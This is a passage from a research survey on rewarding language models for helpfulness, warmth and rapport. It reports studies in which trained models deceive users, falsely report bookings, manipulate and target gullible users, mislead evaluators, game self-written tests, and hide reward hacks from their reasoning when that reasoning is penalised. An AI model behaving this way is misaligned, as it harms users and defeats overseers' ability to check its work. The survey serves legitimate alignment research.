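Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety training into every cycle. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. But the models scored better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so the remedy made the problem harder to notice.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

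In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the policy could still learn harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false reports of success, but the policy learned instead to talk customers out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter missed this even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions classed hiding an error as deception.

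Discouraging the customer from going is arguably worse than lying about the ticket, because a customer with no ticket will find out, while one who decides to stay at home probably won't. The error message may have contributed, since it also included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets afterwards, which made discouragement a natural thing to try. A stronger judge might also have caught the behavior.

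### How much of this carries over to real users?

These experiments show that the behaviour can emerge, but they don't measure how common it is. The models were small and from 2024, although Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern. All the users were simulated. The booking tool consistently failed, and in the advice setting the harmful choice turned out to be enjoyable, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training on conversations of up to ten was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

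Some evidence comes from newer models. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities compared two versions of each text, and the model trained on the version most of them preferred. The models were told to be truthful, but harmful content still increased for nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm.

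The effects vary widely in size. With one training method, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while in Llama's it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Misrepresentation had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6% of descriptions, so it can't explain most of that preference, and much of what the model learned may have been better copywriting.

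People may not give an assistant lower ratings for steering them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. The advisers had been told to pursue their objective and hadn't learned it from ratings, but the result suggests that ratings would do little to discourage such behaviour once it appeared. The flattery in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is a milder example from a real product, though the use of ratings was only one of several changes in that update.

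### Wrong answers that people believed

Paid evaluators are harder for a model to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about them and can exploit only weaknesses that most of them share. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that models could learn to exploit those shared weaknesses through training. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly.

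| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The reading model got better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. In the programming task, no one gave feedback during training. Wen and colleagues had found that evaluators wrote two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests. The policy learned to write faulty, hard-to-read programs that also passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. A policy trained on incomplete tests can therefore learn to mislead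 people who check its work in the same incomplete way. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the answers improved, and the remaining wrong ones misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up challenging it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the original code cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of questions became unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the passage. In their rerun, the trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

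They then gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the new model reason before answering. With the general reward model, training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the text but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original result, because the change of model or the reasoning must have mattered too.

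The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain on the programming task, where the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that cutting long texts is common in training, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates a person with no time to check it.

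That is a reasonable experiment, but it isn't the "standard" training that the original paper described. Its results support a narrower conclusion, that training rewards whatever sounds true when neither the policy nor the grader can find out what is true. This can still happen in collaboration, for example when someone asks about a long contract that they haven't read and have only partly pasted in. Both sides of the dispute accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

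### Scoring after the facts are known

*RLHS* supports its theoretical case for later ratings with an experiment. A simulated customer chooses among three products with a chatbot's help. The chatbot can see all the products' features, but the customer can't. The true result is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks a feature they need. Otherwise it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid. For example, a customer who needs 8K resolution and pays $1,000 for an 8K television when another costs $800 gets 0.8.

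Training on ratings given right after the conversation raised the ratings, but the score for the actual outcome fell below zero. One trained model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. In the hindsight version, another model simulates the purchase, and the evaluator rates the chatbot after learning whether the product met the requirement.

The training used simulated evaluators, but 200 real people then tried the finished chatbots.

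| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew what they had bought | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

This is the best evidence for any of the proposed remedies. The first row also shows the limits of immediate ratings, since people rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on immediate feedback also made models more indifferent to the truth, but it examined models from the same project, so it is not an independent replication.

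As with the spare part, a single fact settles whether the advice was good. Hindsight is less useful when the advice stops something from happening. In the test with real people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone talked out of a good purchase never found out that it was good. A second version of the training shows the evaluator all the facts, which should help, but real customers rarely see them all.

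An assistant might also change what the person wants. If it convinces the customer that 8K was never worth having, they may be happy with the wrong television a month later. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, the reward for bad advice came from the later ratings, because the simulated users enjoyed what they had been talked into.

### Hiding who is easily influenced

If a policy targets gullible users because it can recognise them, a developer could try withholding the information that identifies them. Williams and colleagues tested several versions of this, with half the users being gullible.

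Removing the background notes didn't help when the user's first message still gave strong hints about whether they were gullible. When the hints were faint, the policy struggled to tell users apart in a single exchange but did so easily in two. When both groups had identical opening messages, the policy used the rest of the conversation to guess who was gullible, and behaved harmfully with 75% of gullible users and 20% of the others. Hiding the difference made its targeting less accurate, so it also behaved harmfully with people it would otherwise have left alone.

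In another version, the notes said nothing about character, but gullible users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use descriptions of gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that a description such as "gullible" may have made the original model more careful. A developer could therefore delete every obviously sensitive detail and still leave a clue the policy can use.

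Hiding information about users from the model might work better when few of them are gullible. In the example with ratings of 9 and 4, a policy that can't tell users apart loses 4.8 points by encouraging everyone, so training would discourage that. But a good collaborator has to learn about users to adapt to them, and much of what it learns also helps it tell which ones are gullible.

### Planning less far ahead

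Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose limiting how far ahead training rewards a model for planning. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow. Their method replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t} r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + A_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $A_t$ is how useful the overseer expects the action to be without seeing its results. The policy can still learn a long plan if the overseer approves of each step. But it gains nothing from a step that only makes a later score easier to earn.

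They tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Unit tests give little protection when the model writes them, even though they can't be persuaded as a person can. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then earned a high recorded reward for poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned a lower recorded reward but did better on separate tests it hadn't written. MONA also prevented similar tricks in a simulated loan decision and a simple grid game.

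It doesn't prevent tricks that work in one step, such as sycophancy, an example Farquhar and colleagues give. It therefore wouldn't have helped in the therapy or politics settings, where the rating depended on a single reply, and it wouldn't have stopped the model from falsely reporting that a booking had succeeded. It might help in the advice setting, where the first reply leads to reward by changing what the user does next, but their experiments didn't include conversations with users.

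Farquhar and colleagues also object to scoring by outcomes, which is how hindsight ratings work. In the loan task, the model had to summarise an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and ordinary training taught it to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. MONA stopped this, but the hints returned when the approval came from letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. Hindsight ratings stop an assistant from earning reward by raising false hopes, but they still let it earn reward by influencing the outcome in unintended ways.

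Collaboration is harder to reward without using outcomes. CollabLLM's reward credited each clarifying question with the better work that followed. Under MONA, a question would earn that credit only if the overseer could tell in advance that it was worth asking. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, and in early 2025 they didn't recommend it for the models of the time.

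## What happens when warmth is rewarded directly?

Rewarding warmth makes a model much better at cheering up a simulated user and has little effect on its mathematics or code. The main danger is to its honesty. In the largest experiment on warmth, models trained to be warmer made more factual mistakes and agreed with more false beliefs, especially when the user was sad. However, that experiment trained the models on example replies rather than with a reward, and researchers dispute how much of this was caused by warmth itself.

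### A mood score as the reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, turn comfort into a number by asking a simulated user how it feels. Their training conversations work like this:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays a person with a personality, a problem and a hidden wish, such as wanting praise or wanting someone to listen.
2. After each reply from the policy, the simulator reasons about how the person would feel and updates a mood score between 0 and 100.
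3. It writes the person's next message to fit that mood.
4. The conversation stops at a turn limit, or earlier if the mood falls to zero. The reward is the final mood score divided by 100.

A conversation that leaves the simulated user's mood at 80 therefore gets a reward of 0.8. Naous and colleagues also took the reward from a simulated user, but theirs rated the assistant's answers instead of reporting its own mood.

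The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 500 scenarios. The best version was trained with PPO and wrote a plan before each reply.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support (final mood, out of 100) | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Casual chat (final mood, out of 100) | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Programming | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Following instructions | 70.4 | 68.6 |

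On emotional support, this small model came close to the 82.4 scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of the time. But DeepSeek-V3 also played the user in the test, and Suh and colleagues found that assistants can look much better with a familiar kind of simulated user than with real people. Wang and colleagues didn't test the trained model with people or check whether it had become less truthful or more sycophantic.

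The researchers call the mood score "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change from the person's character, goals and conversation so far. That may make the score repeatable, but it is still a language model's judgment. However, they cite earlier evidence that such scores correlate with results from a psychological questionnaire about relationships.

The hidden wishes matter more because the simulator's mood depends on whether a reply suits them. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the person believes they did nothing wrong and wants the policy to agree, so agreement can earn full marks even if the person was at fault. In another 57, the person wants praise. But 66 other scenarios reward a critical analysis of what happened, and another 66 reward helping the person reflect on it. The policy therefore has to work out which kind of person it is talking to. This skill is useful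 in a friend, but Williams and colleagues' models used it to find gullible users.

During training, the policy praised people more and tried harder to name the feelings behind their words. It rarely gave advice, although 58 of the simulated people wanted it.

Training with a simulated user who kept their wish secret and was harder to please didn't help. The resulting model scored only 66.4 on the ordinary test. Even with tough users, it scored 44.7, while the model trained with the easier user scored 59.6, so the latter hadn't just learned empty encouragement that only an easy user would accept. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives a model too little feedback to learn from early in training.

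### Other ways to put a number on empathy

*EIBench* (2026) rewards each turn as well as the whole conversation. Its simulated user tracks how upset it is and how willing it is to engage, and a reply earns credit for improving either. This helps when a policy says something hurtful in its second message and repairs the damage in its sixth, since a single final score would reward both messages.

*PERM* (2026) uses three AI judges. Two assess the supporter's understanding and how well the reply expresses it, and the third estimates whether the person would feel understood. The reward is the harmonic mean of their scores, with a penalty for poor or padded writing. If the scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, an ordinary average is 0.7, but the harmonic mean is

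$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.9}+\frac{1}{0.9}+\frac{1}{0.3}} = 0.54$$

so beautiful phrasing can't fully make up for a reply that leaves the person feeling misunderstood.

None of this prevents reward hacking. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a reward model for empathy that was right on 93.3% of comparisons like those in its training data but only 69.0% of unfamiliar ones. A policy trained on its score alone soon reached the maximum score, then got worse on held-out test conversations. Adding a check on the reasoning behind the score made training more robust.

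### Scoring each remark in a social exchange

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) rewards social skill more broadly. In its environment, Sotopia, two models play characters with private goals, who might be haggling over a price or trying to agree on a plan. An AI judge scores each character on several measures, including how far it achieved its goal, how the relationship fared and how much it learned.

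A remark can help a conversation without advancing the goal directly, so Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and decide how much each remark had contributed. The reward for remark $t$ on one dimension is

$$r_t = S \times c_t$$

where $S$ is the score for the whole conversation and $c_t$ is the remark's credit, from 0 to 1. A remark with a credit of 0.5 earns 4 in a conversation that scored 8, and 1 in a conversation that scored 2. They rescaled the rewards for goal, relationship and knowledge and averaged them.

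A reward model then learned to predict these averages from the conversation up to that point, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy was trained on its predictions with GRPO. GPT-4o had to read the whole conversation before assigning credit. When it had only what came before each remark, training did no better than imitation.

The table shows results on the hardest scenarios. For secrets, the best score is 0, and a negative score means the character revealed something secret.

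| What training rewarded | Goal | Relationship | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation of GPT-4o only) | 6.76 | 2.49 | 0.00 |
| Goal | 7.21 | 2.49 | 0.00 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 | −0.01 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 3.41 | −0.26 |

Rewarding only the relationship helped characters reach their goals as much as rewarding the goal itself, and rewarding all three dimensions helped even more. The improvement held with five different judges and five different partners, so Yu and colleagues conclude that the policy learned real social skill rather than tricks.

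People's goal ratings rose by only 0.09 points, from 5.80 with the goal-only reward to 5.89 with the combined one, while the judge's rose by 0.60. The gain over imitation also depended heavily on the partner. It was 1.48 points with GPT-4o and 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Yu and colleagues measured more side effects than most researchers do. The combined reward made toxic text less likely under ordinary instructions and didn't change scores on a test of moral judgment. But it lowered the policy's score for keeping secrets from −0.09 to −0.61 on the full set of scenarios. This may be because telling someone a secret is a quick way to seem close to them, though neither the relationship reward nor the knowledge reward caused much leaking by itself.

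### Warmer models made more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer model was more likely to tell people something false, which none of the projects above did. Their *Nature* paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, defines warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead people to infer that it has good intentions and to see it as trustworthy, friendly and sociable.

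The researchers took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five models on the rewrites, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, using *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate examples. To check that the training had worked, they measured whether a small language model assigned each reply a higher probability after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

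Each model then answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training added 8.6 percentage points to the error rate on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, such as a sentence about feeling down, and sometimes added a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe.

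| What the user added to the question | Extra errors from the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions and seems to refer to the harder conditions.

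In one example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, two versions of a model were asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history together" and said that declassified American documents supported the idea of an escape.

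Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **General damage.** Scores on broad knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.
- **Length.** Warm replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
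- **Fine-tuning itself.** Three of the models also trained on "cold" rewrites of the same conversations, which were direct and unemotional. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
- **Fine-tuning as the only route.** Instructing three of the original models to be warm also tended to reduce accuracy, but by less and not as consistently.

The cold models are the most persuasive of these controls, because they were trained on cold rewrites of the same conversations and still didn't get consistently worse. But the cold rewrites are also more concise and direct, so the comparison doesn't isolate warmth perfectly.

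A larger limitation is that no model in the study received a reward for being warm. The models copied examples, and in the human writing they had learned from, warm wording often goes with avoiding disagreement. Training them on warm wording may also have taught them to avoid disagreement. The study therefore shows that warmth and inaccuracy can occur together in training data, but a reward can in principle separate them by giving no credit to a kind reply that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together.

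### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the *Nature* study lacked an important control, a model trained on the same conversations with the replies left as they were. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on the original replies, on warm rewrites and on rewrites whose tone varied with the subject. The averages across the three models are:

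| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm rewrites | Tone varied by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| General knowledge | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Medicine | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| Empathy in counselling, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

Warm rewrites harmed factual accuracy no more than the original replies did. Shi and colleagues attribute the harm to the mismatch between long, varied chats and short factual questions rather than to warmth.

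That goes further than their results allow. Their control weakens the claim that warmth causes the errors on plain questions, but it doesn't explain why the cold models in the *Nature* study did so well after training on the same conversations. They also used nearly ten times as many conversations. Their misconception and medicine tests were multiple-choice, which leaves a model little room to soften an answer. They didn't test these models on factual questions from sad users with false beliefs, where the *Nature* study found the largest effects.

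Shi and colleagues also ran the most direct test of the question, using reinforcement learning to reward empathy, with extra reward terms for length and quality. Empathy rose, but the model recalled fewer facts, contradicted its own beliefs more often under pressure and became slightly more sycophantic. They call the experiment preliminary because it was a single run with one 7-billion-parameter model. Still, the result is consistent with the *Nature* study, even though the researchers were defending warmth.

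### Training for warmth and accuracy together

If constant warmth does harm, a developer could teach a model when to be warm. Shi and colleagues built a second, smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tasks in their tests. They made one version in which every reply was warm, and another in which replies were direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

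Both versions largely preserved factual accuracy. They differed more on an honesty test, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Uniform warmth lowered the score in all three models, by 9 to 23 points. The varied tone raised one model's score by 20 points and lowered the others' by 6 and 8, but it produced less consistent gains in empathy. Even the uniformly warm version gained little on the counselling test, so accuracy may have survived partly because the models hadn't become much warmer.

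*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to weaken the link between warmth and compliance with whatever the user wants by training models on empathetic conversation together with a less agreeable personality. The models became both warmer and safer, though their scores on a general knowledge test fell modestly. The paper's explanation is that warmth and compliance lie in similar directions among a model's internal activations, so increasing one can also increase the other. The measurements only partly support this, because in some models the two directions were already far apart before training.

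Telling a model to stick to the facts has the opposite drawback. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in 390 conversations that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved support. An instruction to be factual made every model less sycophantic, but it also made models withhold warranted support. About half of these new failures were severe, and a developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed them.

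### Warmth and rapport

Warmth is a property of the model's writing, so a judge can score it in a single reply without knowing whether anyone read it. Rapport exists between two partners and takes attention and coordination as well as friendliness. Partners who have rapport can tell each other that an idea won't work.

Psychologists have studied part of this ability as *conversational receptiveness*, which means showing that you have considered another person's view while remaining willing to disagree. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had a language model rewrite critical comments to be more receptive, and 97.9% of the rewrites kept the original verdict. Common measures of sycophancy still rated the rewrites much more sycophantic than the originals, because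 they treat validation and positive wording as signs of sycophancy. Penalising those signs in training would push a model towards bluntness. Rewarding warmth directly would give the model credit whether or not it kept the verdict.

Two hundred people then compared original replies with receptive ones that reached the same conclusion. They rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the person receiving them would be more likely to listen. Receptive versions of model-written replies gained only 0.13 points, probably because the originals were already fairly receptive. The participants were onlookers, though, and someone who has just been told they behaved badly might react differently.

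Isley and colleagues also tried to make two current models more receptive without making them more deferential. They presented each dispute twice, once in the user's words and once as a neutral account of other people's quarrel. Their deference score is the share of disputes in which the model blamed the user less in the user's version than in the neutral one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.50 means no favouritism.

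| Model | Unchanged | Told to be receptive | Judges first, then rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Asking the model to be receptive shifted its verdicts towards the user. When it first wrote its answer and then revised only the manner, the verdicts barely changed, but the replies still became far more receptive. This supports the idea that warmth and agreement tend to occur together but don't have to.

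### Should rapport be a target at all?

There is a good argument for leaving rapport out of the reward and letting it develop from good work. People come to trust a colleague who remembers what they said, admits mistakes and catches errors before the deadline. That trust is useful because it is evidence of those habits. If training rewards trust itself, a policy can learn easier ways to get it, such as praising people, agreeing with them or sharing a secret it should have kept. A reward for the quality of the work would still favour rapport wherever rapport helped. Suppose an assistant's correction is right 90% of the time, and people act on it 40% of the time when it is blunt and 70% when it is receptive. The blunt version leads to a right correction in 36% of cases and the receptive one in 63%, so scoring the final work would already reward the receptive manner.

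The strongest objection to this argument is that the benefits of rapport come too late and too unevenly for such a reward to capture. Someone who feels listened to on Monday may raise a doubt on Thursday that saves the project, and a trainer is unlikely to trace that back to Monday's conversation. Sotopia-RL offers some support for this objection. Rewarding the relationship alone achieved the characters' goals as well as rewarding the goals did, so the relationship score seems to have carried information about what would work later. A policy trained only on results may also learn to do without the person, and the curt models in *FIGS* suggest that warmth doesn't persist on its own when developers train for something else.

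However, the Sotopia result is weaker than it looks. The difference between 7.24 and 7.21 is too small to mean anything, and Yu and colleagues found that modest changes in the weights moved the goal score by half a point or more. An AI judge gave both scores. The characters were also pursuing private goals, sometimes against their partner's interests, and critics of rewarding rapport worry about models that build relationships to get their way.

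The argument for treating rapport as a by-product seems stronger for shared work, because there is a result to reward and a judgment to protect. It is much weaker for a conversation with someone who is grieving, because there may be no other work for the rapport to come from, and feeling understood may be most of what the person wanted. A reward like RLVER's makes more sense there, provided that someone also checks what the model said to get it.

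A trainer could also settle the judgment first and then reward how it is expressed, following the order that worked for Isley and colleagues. If every reply in a GRPO group reached the same conclusion, a reward for receptiveness could favour only the replies that expressed it better. Isley and colleagues didn't try training, and the approach would need a judge that could reliably tell a more gently worded verdict from a weaker one.

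## Can written criteria, AI judges and combined scores do better?

A list of written criteria usually works better as a reward than an AI judge's overall grade. In mathematics, combined scores have worked best when correctness took priority over everything else. But the evidence comes from medical answers, short stories, research plans, mathematics problems, puzzle games and safety tests, and none of these studies had people work with the trained model. For collaboration, they only suggest methods to try.

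### From a checklist to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the overall grade with a checklist written for each question. A language model reads the question and a reference answer, then writes at least seven criteria that a judge can check one at a time. The model labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid).

In one example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but correcting the acidosis too fast is risky, so the reference answer is about 150. Under the written criteria, using the formula and recommending 150 units are both essential, explaining why the patient should get only part of the full amount is important, and interpreting one of the blood results is optional.

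The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $j$ met and 0 if not. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for those about avoiding a pitfall.

A weighted sum can give an answer with a serious error the same score as one with minor omissions. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria worth 1 point each, two important ones worth 0.7 each and an optional one worth 0.3. An answer that recommends the right dose but leaves out one explanation and the optional remark scores 2.7 out of 3.7, or 0.73. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but does everything else also scores 0.73, even though under the instructions for writing rubrics, an answer that misses an essential point is invalid. In a second version, which did best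 overall, the judge sees all the criteria and their labels and gives a single grade from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested it on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The table shows the results when the training questions also came from HealthBench.

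| What supplied the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall grade | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade after comparing the answer with a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |

About two-thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9% came from giving the judge a reference answer, and the rest came from turning that answer into a checklist. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubrics significantly beat grading against a reference, but the difference is only 0.3 points.

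HealthBench also suits the method because it is scored with rubrics, and the same judge supplied the reward and scored the main tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test without this problem, the relative gain over the overall grade was at most 7%.

Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct. But question-specific criteria can also be wrong. The reference answer to one chemistry question is just that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, yet the rubric has seven criteria. One requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", a word in the question that is apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". An answer would lose marks for questioning the word instead of explaining it.

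Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning steps in mathematics even when the final answer is right.

### A rubric for a writing session

Suppose someone spends an afternoon writing a personal statement for a nursing course with a model's help. A rubric for the session, using the same weights, might look like this:

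| Criterion | Weight | Can the transcript settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The final draft is under 500 words | 1.0 | Yes, a program can count them |
| Every claim about the applicant's experience comes from their own messages | 1.0 | Yes, a judge can look for each one |
| The model asks about the hospital placement before describing it | 0.7 | Yes |
| The model gives a reason for each large cut | 0.7 | Yes, but not whether the applicant understood it |
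| The model avoids praising passages that need work | 0.9 | Partly, because the judge has to decide which passages need work |
| The applicant decides what the statement argues | 1.0 | Partly, because "fine, go with that" could be a decision or tiredness |
| The draft sounds like the applicant | 0.7 | No, someone who knows them has to read it |
| The applicant could write the next one with less help | 0.7 | No, this needs a test weeks later |

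The criteria that a judge can settle from the transcript account for 3.4 of the 6.7 points, about half the score. They are fairly easy to game. A policy can ask about the placement and ignore the answer, or give a reason for every cut without making the right cuts.

A judge will still answer if a trainer asks it about the last two criteria, but it would be better to ask the applicant. A judge that always says yes does no harm, because it leaves the advantages unchanged. If it says yes more often when the draft is polished, though, training will reward polish as if it made the draft sound like the applicant.

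A personal statement has no reference answer either, so the most comparable result in Gunjal and colleagues' table is the 32.0% for rubrics written without one. The applicant could partly make up for the missing reference answer by choosing the criteria at the start, but many people discover what they want only when they see a draft they dislike.

### How reliable are the judges?

AI judges give noisy grades. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, had Claude Opus 4.1 grade the same short story several times, and the scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. If one story is truly 3 points better than another, grading each once will put them in the wrong order about one time in three. Averaging six gradings of each story cuts this to about one in eight.

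Averaging doesn't help if the judge consistently rewards the wrong thing. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward model for mathematics on 750 responses to 250 problems whose answers are hard for a program to check. With a lenient pass mark, the reward model accepted 92% of the right answers but also 46% of the wrong ones. With a strict pass mark, it accepted 62% of the right answers and 18% of the wrong ones. The best checking program tested accepted 68% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

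These are errors on problems that have a right answer. To calculate a similar error rate for a judge of rapport, someone would first have to decide which conversations had rapport.

Rubrics make judges more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues gave judges of several sizes pairs of medical answers, one approved by clinicians and one that a model had deliberately made worse. Every judge picked the better answer more often when it had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%.

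The worse answers in that test had faults such as a missing safety warning. Training is a harder test of a judge because it steers the policy toward faults the judge misses. Williams and colleagues' AI filter, for example, stopped the false booking reports but missed the deception that replaced them. A developer can at least test with a different judge from the one used in training, just as testing with several simulated users exposes an assistant that suits only one of them.

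### Penalising what a model admits

Many rubric criteria are visible signs of an underlying quality, such as admitting uncertainty as a sign of honesty. In October 2026, Google reported what happened when training accidentally put pressure on one such sign.

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Google doesn't penalise what a model writes there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains why with the example of a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details.

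Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its hacks at the start and 36.4% by the end. If hacks increased in proportion to their signs in the solutions, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

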